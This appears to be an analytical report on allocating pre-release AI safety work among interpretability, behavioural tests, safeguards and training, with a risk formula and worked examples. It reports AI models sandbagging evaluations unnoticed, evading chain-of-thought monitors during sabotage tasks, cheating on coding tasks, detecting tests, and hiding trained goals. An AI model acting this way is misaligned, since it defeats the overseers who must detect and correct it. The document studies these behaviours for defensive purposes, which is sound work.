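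In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models still had little control over how they wrote their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that cannot change its reasoning on request will probably also struggle to hide its intentions from a monitor.

Astra came out six months later and was much better at changing its reasoning when told to. OpenAI tested it on more than 13,000 tasks. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express.

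OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was also less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The company therefore thinks the risk may largely apply to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model has to write more down when a task is hard.

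OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

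This makes the findings less alarming, but there are reasons for caution. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's statement in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that monitorability also declined in its standard evaluations, where nobody encouraged Astra to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decline as "substantial". If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could mean that Astra wrote down less evidence against itself, even if its behaviour was no better. The drop also conflicts with the results of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, in which Astra went beyond its task far more often than Sol did.

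The share of models' thinking that appears in their written reasoning will probably keep falling. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before writing each token of reasoning. This seems to make them more capable, but it may leave less of their thinking in writing. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

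In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes in how the company builds its models. Models that predict text better before any further training, and models with some newer architectures, can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can give models more control over the reasoning they do write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. In some of the tests, however, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

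Developers could slow the decline if they were willing to pay for it. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but Inc. Russia notes that it needs more compute. Hobbhahn wanted companies to accept this kind of tradeoff, but even in 2025 he recognised that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might refuse it. By six weeks before a launch, the company has chosen the model's architecture and done most of the training, so the safety team has to work with whatever chain of thought the model has.

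The evidence from Astra weakens the case for putting other methods first but does not overturn it, because access limits don't depend on what a model writes about its reasons, and monitors can still read its actions. Hobbhahn planned for this fallback. But it is likely to have greater drawbacks, because a monitor that sees only actions may catch a problem later, and tighter limits make the model less useful.

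Behavioural evaluation also becomes less reliable, because evaluators lose their easiest way to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Hobbhahn wanted layers of protection that fail independently, but this one change could weaken two of them at once.

A company with six weeks until release should find out early how much it can rely on its model's chain of thought. In the first week, staff could test the monitor twice on a set of tasks with known misbehaviour, once with the model's reasoning included and once with only its actions. If the monitor catches nearly as much from actions alone, a less informative chain of thought would do little harm to monitoring. If it catches far less, the company has to consider how much misbehaviour it would miss if the chain of thought stopped revealing the model's intentions, and what other evidence could replace it.

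Probes are one candidate, since they do not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI says its results show the need to audit alignment in ways that go beyond the chain of thought, and Financial Express reports that the company is investigating how to monitor activations. Nanda, whose list Segerie criticises, argues in defence of interpretability that black-box methods are unreliable too. This makes a few well-tested probes a better use of the interpretability team's six weeks than they would have been when every model wrote its plans out in full, though it does not show that a developer should try to explain a whole model before release.

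## The case for a mixed portfolio with interpretability in a supporting role

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable protection against a deceptive model. In May 2025 he wrote that he no longer thought so, and that without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor black-box testing will become highly reliable for AI far more capable than people. As a rough standard for "highly reliable", he suggested a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. On this view, a developer should combine several imperfect methods, and interpretability is worth including because it is likely to miss different things from the others.

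### Why nobody can prove that deception is absent

Nanda accepts that a deceptive model could probably fake its outputs more easily than its internal computations. But he thinks people who conclude from this that developers must rely on interpretability are holding black-box methods to a standard that interpretability also fails to meet.

An interpretability team might show that a model is deceptive by finding a hidden goal and demonstrating that it affects the model's behaviour. To rule out deception, the team would have to understand nearly all of the model, and Nanda asks whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent would be enough. Amodei roughly estimates that a small model has a billion concepts, so explaining 99.99 per cent of them would still leave 100,000 unexplained.

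There are several reasons to expect gaps in what interpretability finds. Networks can spread one concept across many neurons and use the same neurons for other concepts, which researchers call superposition. Tools such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) separate these concepts only approximately. Models also seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they struggle to measure how much they have understood. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that existing tools cannot read.

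Developers might get round this by running only the part of the model that staff understand, so that a deceptive mechanism in the rest could do nothing. But the part they think they understand could still carry hidden information in the exact strength of each feature or in combinations of features. Nobody is close to explaining enough of a large model to try this.

Black-box methods cannot rule out deception either, but Nanda thinks there are cleverer tests than just asking the model questions. Staff can edit the model's chain of thought so that it seems to have already concluded it is not being tested. They can also question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or set up a honeypot, which is a fake opportunity to misbehave. These tests make deception harder and riskier for the model.

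Nanda is not very confident about the long-term part of his argument because, he says, he cannot predict what thousands of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover. This uncertainty matters little to a developer six weeks before a launch.

### What interpretability can add

Nanda suggests several supporting roles for interpretability, none of which requires understanding the whole model. The simplest is a first layer of monitoring that uses little compute. If a coding model takes a million actions a day and a probe flags 1 per cent of them as suspicious, a second language model has to read the reasoning behind only 10,000 actions.

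This arrangement saves money but gives up some of the benefit of two different checks, because the second model does not check harmful actions that the probe misses. Running both checks on every action would let each catch what the other misses but would cost much more. A company could compromise by also sending the second model a random sample of the actions that the probe did not flag.

Interpretability can also improve behavioural evaluation. Staff can use steering vectors to make a model less likely to treat a situation as a test, as Anthropic did when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming.

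Interpretability can also help staff investigate strange behaviour. If a model puts a security flaw in important code, staff might use an interpretability tool to find a possible explanation, which they could then test by changing the instructions or the task. The tool does not have to be reliable for this, because the tests do not depend on it.

In May 2025, Nanda said that interpretability would probably not be his first choice for making early powerful systems safer, because monitoring the chain of thought seemed easier. Astra has since weakened that reason, so probes probably deserve a larger share of the work than his ranking implied.

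Shah and colleagues had given interpretability a similar place in Google DeepMind's published approach a month earlier. They describe two lines of defence against misalignment. One is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people supervise it. The other is to use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. Interpretability can make both more effective, but it is not a separate line of defence.

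### Many checks and a way to go back

A portfolio also needs a procedure for responding when a check finds a problem. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed one in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. He does not expect researchers to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular training attempt will work, but he thinks they can still catch and correct most failures in models about as capable as human experts.

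Under his plan, a developer trains the model and audits it at several points, using many methods at once. If an audit finds a warning sign, staff look for an approximate cause, go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain it differently. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they have to change the plan. After release, they keep monitoring the model and return to training if they find a serious warning sign.

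Bowman thinks about half a dozen largely independent checks, each built to a high standard, should be enough for these models. They would include interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring after release. To pass them all, a model would have to hide its intentions from people reading its reasoning and its internal features, and tell real opportunities from staged ones. No single check would be strong enough, and Bowman does not claim the combination is guaranteed to work.

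In this plan, interpretability can warn staff of a fault and help them find which training data caused it, so that they do not simply train away the visible symptom. Sometimes simpler methods can do both. During the training of Claude 3.7, Anthropic found through evaluations that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed this by adjusting the training.

Repeated audits also make it more likely that a bad model will pass by luck, the same problem Amodei raised about using interpretability results to guide training. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might be able to repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through. He suggests adding new checks late in the process if many repetitions prove necessary.

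Six weeks allow for only a few repetitions anyway. If each audit and each round of retraining takes a week, the company can complete three cycles before launch, with no time left to audit the results of the third retraining. The limit on repetitions is therefore less of a worry than the quality of the first audit. Testing the checks themselves would also help. Bowman proposes that a team with full knowledge of the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If the team succeeds, the checks need work, but its failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

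In 2025 Bowman wrote that he knew of almost no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. The 2026 Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution, because nobody stopped the agents before they did harm, and even an effective check has to run early enough to be useful.

### How Google DeepMind moved its interpretability staff

Bowman's plan includes interpretability but leaves open which interpretability work to do. Google DeepMind's team had to decide this in 2025 and published unusually detailed reasons.

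Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they could turn any activation into a readable list of concepts, which would make many other tasks easier. The team improved SAEs on the usual measures, such as how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of features. But the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later acknowledged that it had learned little from these measures about whether its hope was realistic, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful.

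Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that people could judge without knowing anything about interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They built detectors from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models, using 4,046 training examples. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from different sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the harmless messages were meant to look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding instruction in capital letters.

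The researchers expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar messages. An ordinary linear probe uses all the numbers in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. They thought a probe that used only a few SAE features would be more likely to pick up the harmful intent itself.

The linear probe instead outperformed the SAE probes. The team measured the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful message above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar messages. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar messages. Training the SAEs further on conversations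 closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by an SAE, the probe's performance on unfamiliar messages fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with those trained further.

SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar faults before the final comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score may be partly due to the SAEs. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such faults about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler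 ones even in difficult conditions, where SAEs might have had an advantage.

Smith and colleagues say their own results would not have been enough to change the team's direction, but other researchers had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and removing knowledge from them. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks where they beat simple methods. It gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other projects, including the study of models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. It kept SAEs for investigating mysterious behaviour and did not advise everyone else to abandon them.

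The experiment has some limits as a guide to assigning staff. The linear probe was almost perfect, so SAEs could have matched it but had almost no room to beat it. The researchers also could not tell whether the SAEs failed because of faults that someone might fix, or because harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts. The linear probe is itself a white-box method. The results are a good reason to prefer interpretability tools that need fewer resources for a known problem, but they do not show that a developer should do less interpretability overall.

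### The rules of pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer models almost completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the next day, Nanda described this as a shift towards research that the team could test on today's models. The team had found progress towards near-complete reverse-engineering disappointing. Newer models also showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as cheating and evaluation awareness, that earlier models had rarely shown.

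Under the new approach, researchers choose a safety goal and then a proxy task, a stand-in for the goal that they can measure on current models. If the goal is to find hidden objectives in future systems, for example, some researchers could train a hidden objective into a model and others, who do not know what it is, could try to discover it. Google DeepMind advises researchers to ask whether success on the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a model that lies more carefully.

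The team also requires its researchers to compare their methods with simple baselines, and they normally try the simple methods first. It adopted this rule because it had noticed that interpretability researchers, including its own, were too attracted to complicated techniques.

Finally, the team limits the time it spends on exploration. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and drops it if there are no signs of progress. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task can set one fixed-length extension, and should preferably discuss it with someone outside the project. These limits are for research. If a launch is six weeks away, two weeks is a third of the remaining time, so a safety team preparing a release might need to decide after two or three days.

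One project that members of the team supervised shows how interpretability can support alignment training. Sometimes every training example contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as a hint that the model is in training. The researchers tried to stop a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

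### Whether practical work drives out science

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind the change. He thinks that people who keep asking how their work will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, are less likely to make important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

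Ngo also worries that much of AI safety no longer tries to solve misalignment. He would like more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of the field but fears it could drift. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests might begin as a way to fix the models and end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

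Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Better monitoring or supervision might prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would. Ngo later said he regretted calling the work "marginalist". He does not believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles, but he thinks relying on engineering means relying on luck.

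The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it, though its members disagree about how much. The team argues that researchers already tend to prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good by being practical. It also describes the two-week limit as a point to make a conscious decision, and says that researchers can try several approaches to the same hard problem.

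There is some evidence that too much structure could harm research. A project linked to Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic began with a vague question about what a model's assistant character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. They could then test whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind thinks the researchers might have found nothing if they had started with a proxy task. But it also thinks Lindsey's team can work with less structure than most, because its members have very good judgement and early access to new models.

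Ngo's objection is more relevant to research funding than to the six weeks before a launch, because anyone is unlikely to discover the foundations of intelligence in that time. But the weakness he identifies in the portfolio also affects a release. A developer has to decide in advance whether a model is safe enough, and imperfect checks can reduce the risk without showing how much remains. In reply, Shah defends the value of such checks but does not solve this problem.

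### Whether metrics drive out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, makes a different objection. Pragmatic researchers want both to understand models and to improve results on measurable tasks. The post argues that the second aim will displace the first because it is much easier to score. Its example is tools that use a language model to describe activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the language model may invent thoughts that the monitored model never had. The post concludes that researchers should commit to one of the two aims.

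A team could keep raising a detector's score on planted faults without learning why it works, and then not know whether it will still work on the next model. This risk is greatest before a launch, when managers want numbers. Google DeepMind's main answer is that a proxy task can measure understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives users can predict which small change to its instructions will stop the deception, then test the prediction.

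The division between understanding and metrics also seems too sharp. In the experiment on harmful intent, the SAEs scored worse than the probe, but understanding one of their features exposed a fault in the data and probably made the probe more reliable. The team's experience in 2024 also suggests that researchers who aim for understanding still end up following a metric. Theirs was reconstruction error, which turned out to be a poor measure of understanding.

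Current models may also be poor substitutes for future ones. One black-box method that works well today is to write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model finish the sentence. In the discussion of the December announcement, one commenter expected more capable models to notice this trick and resist it. If they do, a comparison on today's models could favour the method just before it stops working. The commenter suggested training a model to know about the trick and then repeating the comparison. A developer could do this for the few checks that matter most to its release decision.

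### How large each share should be

None of these proposals gives the share of staff or computing time that interpretability should get. Bowman wants about six checks, but dividing resources equally among them would make little sense when a probe might need two people and a good set of disguised tests might need ten. Google DeepMind's advice is about which work interpretability researchers should do, so it is little help in deciding how many of them to employ.

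The supply of specialists limits the choice. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, about as many people as the whole safety staff of the company in the six-week example. The estimate is rough, and the review's list of people associated with the approach includes Amodei, who is better known for supporting more ambitious work.

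The right share for interpretability also depends on what the other checks miss. If a probe and a monitor fail on the same harmful actions, having both adds little, however different they look. If the probe catches harmful actions that the monitor misses, it could be worth keeping even if it is less accurate overall. The right share can change from one model to the next.

A company with ten people building probes and nobody testing its monitor, or the reverse, should probably move some of them to the neglected work. To decide how many, it would need to estimate how much harm another week of each kind of work is likely to prevent.

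## How to compare a week of interpretability with a week of other safety work

A developer choosing between methods has to compare how much risk each would remove for the same effort. Barez and colleagues want investors in interpretability to compare the safety it would add with other uses of the same resource, and a developer can do this for a week of staff and computer time. The estimate should cover only the next week's work, because a method that has been very useful so far may remove little further risk.

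### A formula for the risk

A simple model divides the risk of a release into three parts:

*R* = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*

Here *p* is the chance that the model is seriously misaligned. If it is, *d* is the chance that the developer finds this out before release and fixes the model or holds it back. If the developer misses the misalignment, *h* is the chance that it leads to serious harm. *R* is the overall chance of serious harm from misalignment after release.

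Alignment training mainly lowers *p*, and safeguards lower *h*. Behavioural evaluation and interpretability both raise *d*, but only if the developer acts on the results. Discovering a hidden goal does not raise *d* if the developer releases the model anyway.

Anthropic's risk reports have a similar structure, though they don't multiply probabilities in this way. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). Anthropic argued that its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, which is a claim about *p*. It also relied on an alignment assessment that used simulated scenarios and interpretability, which is evidence about *d*. Finally, it listed factors that would lower *h* by limiting the danger from each route to harm, such as a rogue copy of the model running inside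 the company.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose the company with six weeks until launch thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model is seriously misaligned. Its behavioural tests would catch 60 per cent of such models, and half of those they missed would cause serious harm. The risk of serious harm is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.0 per cent. The company can assign the same staff and computers to one of three jobs for the next two weeks.

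| Use of the two weeks | *p* | *d* | *h* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further safety work | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00% |
| Interpretability | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75% |
| Safeguards | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70% |
| Alignment training | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80% |

Safeguards are the slightly better use of the two weeks. They would remove 30 per cent of the risk, compared with 25 per cent for interpretability.

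To break even with the safeguards, interpretability has to catch 30 per cent of the misaligned models that the behavioural tests miss. That would reduce the share of all misaligned models that the company misses from 40 per cent to 28 per cent. In the table, interpretability catches only 25 per cent of the models that the tests miss.

Because the three factors multiply, the ranking depends on the fraction by which each method reduces its own factor, not on how likely misalignment was to begin with. A company that puts *p* at 50 per cent should be ten times as worried as one that puts it at 5 per cent, but if each method removes the same fraction of the risk for both, both should start with safeguards. A higher *p* is a reason to delay the launch and do more safety work of every kind.

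The company also has to decide when to switch methods. Suppose it spends the first two weeks on safeguards and fixes the most obvious weaknesses. Two more weeks on safeguards might then reduce *h* by only another 10 per cent, which would lower the risk from 0.70 to 0.63 per cent. Two weeks of interpretability would instead lower it to about 0.53 per cent. Interpretability therefore becomes the better choice after the first two weeks, because the most obvious weaknesses in the safeguards have already been fixed.

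### When two methods miss the same faults

These figures depend on interpretability finding many faults that behavioural tests miss. If it mostly finds the same ones, *d* might rise only from 0.60 to 0.62. The risk would then be 0.95 per cent, very little gain for two weeks of work.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this overlap. They use it for an AI system and the AI that audits it, but it applies to any two checks. If one check misses a fault with probability *a*, the other misses it with probability *b*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is:

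*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

In the example, the behavioural tests miss 40 per cent of misaligned models. Suppose an interpretability tool is much weaker and misses 70 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss only 28 per cent, so even this weak tool reaches the break-even point. If the correlation between the misses is about 0.09, *d* is 0.70, as in the table. At about 0.45, *d* is only 0.62. At about 0.53, the tool adds nothing, because the behavioural tests already find every fault it can find.

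Checks can fail together even when different people build them. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Later theory attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. A well-hidden goal may similarly be hard for every check to find.

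*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows how the overlap can change within a single model. The experiment used a model trained to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, when business customers asked about renting computer chips, and to deny having this goal. The model was trained to behave normally with free users. When the prompt described the user as a business customer, a probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest ones, though nobody could have told the two apart from the text alone.

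When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the model's denials, no more than its rate of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal in this role. If staff tested the model only as free users, both the behavioural tests and the probe would miss the goal. So a developer can't assume that two checks will fail independently just because one uses text and the other uses activations.

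Across eight models with planted goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues got about the same median accuracy as the probe by asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This check needs access to the model's output probabilities, but it doesn't require training a probe. If the company can run the check in an afternoon, the probe should get credit only for faults that the check misses.

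Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the chance of all a developer's safety methods failing at once can depend heavily on whether they fail in the same cases. If ten methods each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all ten fail together about once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10 per cent. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different conditions from existing ones, even if it is less reliable than one that fails in the same conditions.

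Dung and Mai compare several alignment methods against seven general conditions that might make them fail. Training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of these, while representation engineering is vulnerable to only two. This is a reason to combine them, although both are vulnerable to a model that becomes deceptive early in training. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on theory rather than measured failures.

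### What a single result is worth

A developer also needs to know how much one result should change its mind. Suppose an interpretability tool flags 30 per cent of misaligned models and 10 per cent of aligned ones. If 50 out of 1,000 models are misaligned, the tool will flag 15 of them, along with 95 of the 950 aligned models.

An alarm therefore raises the company's suspicion sharply, from 5 per cent to 15 out of 110, or 13.6 per cent. About six out of seven alarms are still false, so staff need time to investigate. A clean result lowers the suspicion only slightly, to 35 out of 890, or 3.9 per cent, because the tool misses most misaligned models.

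The company should account for earlier tests when it sets its starting suspicion. If the model has already passed behavioural tests that catch 60 per cent of misaligned models and raise no false alarms, the company should start from about 2 per cent. If the two checks fail independently, an alarm would then raise its suspicion only to about 6 per cent.

Whether any of these changes matters depends on what the company would do differently. Doctors have a similar problem when deciding whether to order a test, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that a test is useful only if its result is likely to affect how the doctor manages the patient. Pauker and Kassirer, who developed this approach in the 1970s, began with the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making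 for TB* describes two further thresholds that apply when an imperfect test is available. The doctor should rule out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

An AI developer can work out the same thresholds. Suppose the company thinks that releasing a misaligned model would be ten times as bad as delaying the launch, and that a delay would be long enough to fix the problem. It should delay if it puts the chance of misalignment above 10 per cent. Without the tool, it would release the model at 5 per cent. An alarm from the tool would change this decision, so the tool has some value.

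With this tool and this threshold, a result can change the decision only if the company's starting suspicion is between about 3.6 and 12.5 per cent. Below this range, the company would release the model even after an alarm, and above it, the company would delay even after a clean result.

The tool is worth fairly little even if the chance that the model is misaligned is 5 per cent. Without the tool, the expected loss from releasing the model is 0.05 × 10, or half the loss from a delay. With it, the company has an 11 per cent chance of getting an alarm and delaying, and a 3.5 per cent chance of releasing a misaligned model after a clean result. The expected loss is then 0.11 + (0.035 × 10), or 0.46 of the loss from a delay. The tool therefore saves 4 per cent of the loss from a delay. If the delay would last six weeks, the company should be willing to give up less than two days to run the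 tool.

The tool's value depends on how much worse it is to release a misaligned model than to delay. If release were 20 times as bad, a 5 per cent chance of misalignment would leave the company undecided, and the tool would be worth 19 per cent as much as avoiding a delay. If release were 50 times as bad, the company would delay regardless of the tool's result, so the result would have no value for this decision.

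*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* applies a similar standard to research, counting a finding as actionable only if it informs a decision that people would not otherwise have made and that serves a purpose outside interpretability. Under this standard, a finding that didn't affect the release date could still be useful if it changed what the monitors looked for or which customers got access first. Before assigning staff to an interpretability project, a manager could ask them to write down what the company would do if the project found signs of a problem and what it would do if it found none. If the two answers are the same, the project can probably wait until after the launch.

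### How a tool can make a release less safe

Managers may take a clean result as stronger evidence than it is, which can leave them worse off than if they had never had it. A person who understood the result perfectly would lose at most the time it took, because they could always ignore it. Suppose an interpretability tool raises *d* from 0.60 to 0.62, and this reassures managers so much that they give the model wider access to the company's systems. If this raises *h* from 0.50 to 0.60, the risk becomes 1.14 per cent, higher than before anyone used the tool. Even a rise in *h* to 0.53 would cancel the benefit.

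Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. In their example, a team reports finding no circuit for deception after examining only 30 per cent of the model's computations, so one could still exist in the other 70 per cent.

Such a report still has some value. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and the team would always find it in the part examined, a clean result lowers the estimated chance that the circuit exists from 5 per cent to about 3.6 per cent. But both assumptions are generous. Barez and colleagues also assume that somebody can measure the share examined, which is hard for a real model.

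In a second example, the team studies the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contribute to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. However, features with harmless descriptions may also contribute to deception, and the team never examined those.

Barez and colleagues recommend that teams state exactly what they covered and the limits of their tools. A team could report that it found no deception circuit among the components that scored in the top 10 per cent for influence on the output, instead of saying that the model has none. A manager would then be less likely to relax safeguards because of a search that covered only a small part of the model.

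Behavioural tests can also create false confidence. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. The two organisations had seen much of the same evidence but still disagreed about something close to *d*.

### The cost of waiting for more understanding

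Barez and colleagues also warn that overinvesting in interpretability may leave systems less safe overall if it takes resources away from behavioural safeguards or alignment training that could reduce risk sooner.

Barez and colleagues say that trying to understand a model completely before deploying it may be a trap. Complete understanding may be impossible in practice, and for general AI services, partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may already be safe enough. Waiting would also delay the model's benefits and the feedback from its use that could help safety research. They suggest deploying models with effective safeguards, continuing interpretability research, and adding interpretability tools when they are ready.

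This is a good argument against making every release wait for complete understanding, but it is less convincing for the most powerful models. Barez and colleagues make an exception for high-stakes uses, which could well include running a model that can act on its own inside a developer's systems. Feedback from deployment is also less useful if the first clear sign of misalignment is an incident that nobody can undo. The argument therefore depends on whether the safeguards are good enough to keep *h* low while the developer learns.

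### What the formula leaves out

Developers do not know the inputs precisely. Anthropic describes its overall risk estimates in words. Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 called the risk of sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe ["very low, but not completely negligible"]. In August 2026 the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change shows which way the risk moved, but nobody could use it to choose between two weeks of probing and two weeks of monitoring.

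A developer can measure some of the inputs to this comparison better than others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Staff take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour in these replies. After release, they check the estimate against real use. The method works best for fairly common faults and is unlikely to reveal a goal that the model almost never acts on. It may also miss faults that develop over a long task, because each simulation covers only one reply.

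Staff can estimate how well safeguards work by staging attacks on them. Estimating *d* is harder because nobody knows how many misaligned models have passed every test. Researchers can plant faults in models and count how many a tool finds, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

When the inputs are this uncertain, a range is more useful than a single figure. If interpretability might catch between 5 and 40 per cent of what the behavioural tests miss, the risk after two weeks would be between 0.95 and 0.60 per cent. The figure for safeguards, 0.70 per cent, falls inside this range, so the company could spend a day or two finding out which end is more likely before it commits the full two weeks.

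The three factors also affect each other. Alignment training might lower *p* from 0.05 to 0.04 but teach the remaining misaligned models to hide better. If this lowered *d* from 0.60 to 0.50, the risk would stay at 1.0 per cent. A model that is better at deception may be harder both to detect and to contain. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to argue that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it.

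Interpretability can also lower *h* if the developer reuses a probe from an audit to monitor the released model, so counting only its effect on *d* would understate its usefulness.

A single value of *d* also hides differences between faults. Suppose the 1.0 per cent risk comes from two equally common kinds of misaligned model that the tests miss. Careless ones cause serious harm 20 per cent of the time, and careful ones do so 80 per cent of the time. An interpretability tool that caught half of the careless models would reduce the risk to 0.9 per cent, while one that caught half of the careful models would reduce it to 0.6 per cent. Either tool would raise *d* from 0.60 to 0.70. The team should therefore look for the most dangerous faults that other methods miss, even if they are harder to find.

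The formula covers only one release. An interpretability team that finds nothing before this launch may still learn something that makes the next model safer, and the formula leaves this out. Alignment training and safeguards can also have lasting benefits, since a good monitor may need only small changes for the next model. A company should count these benefits separately and be careful about using them to justify leaving a known weakness in the model it is about to release.

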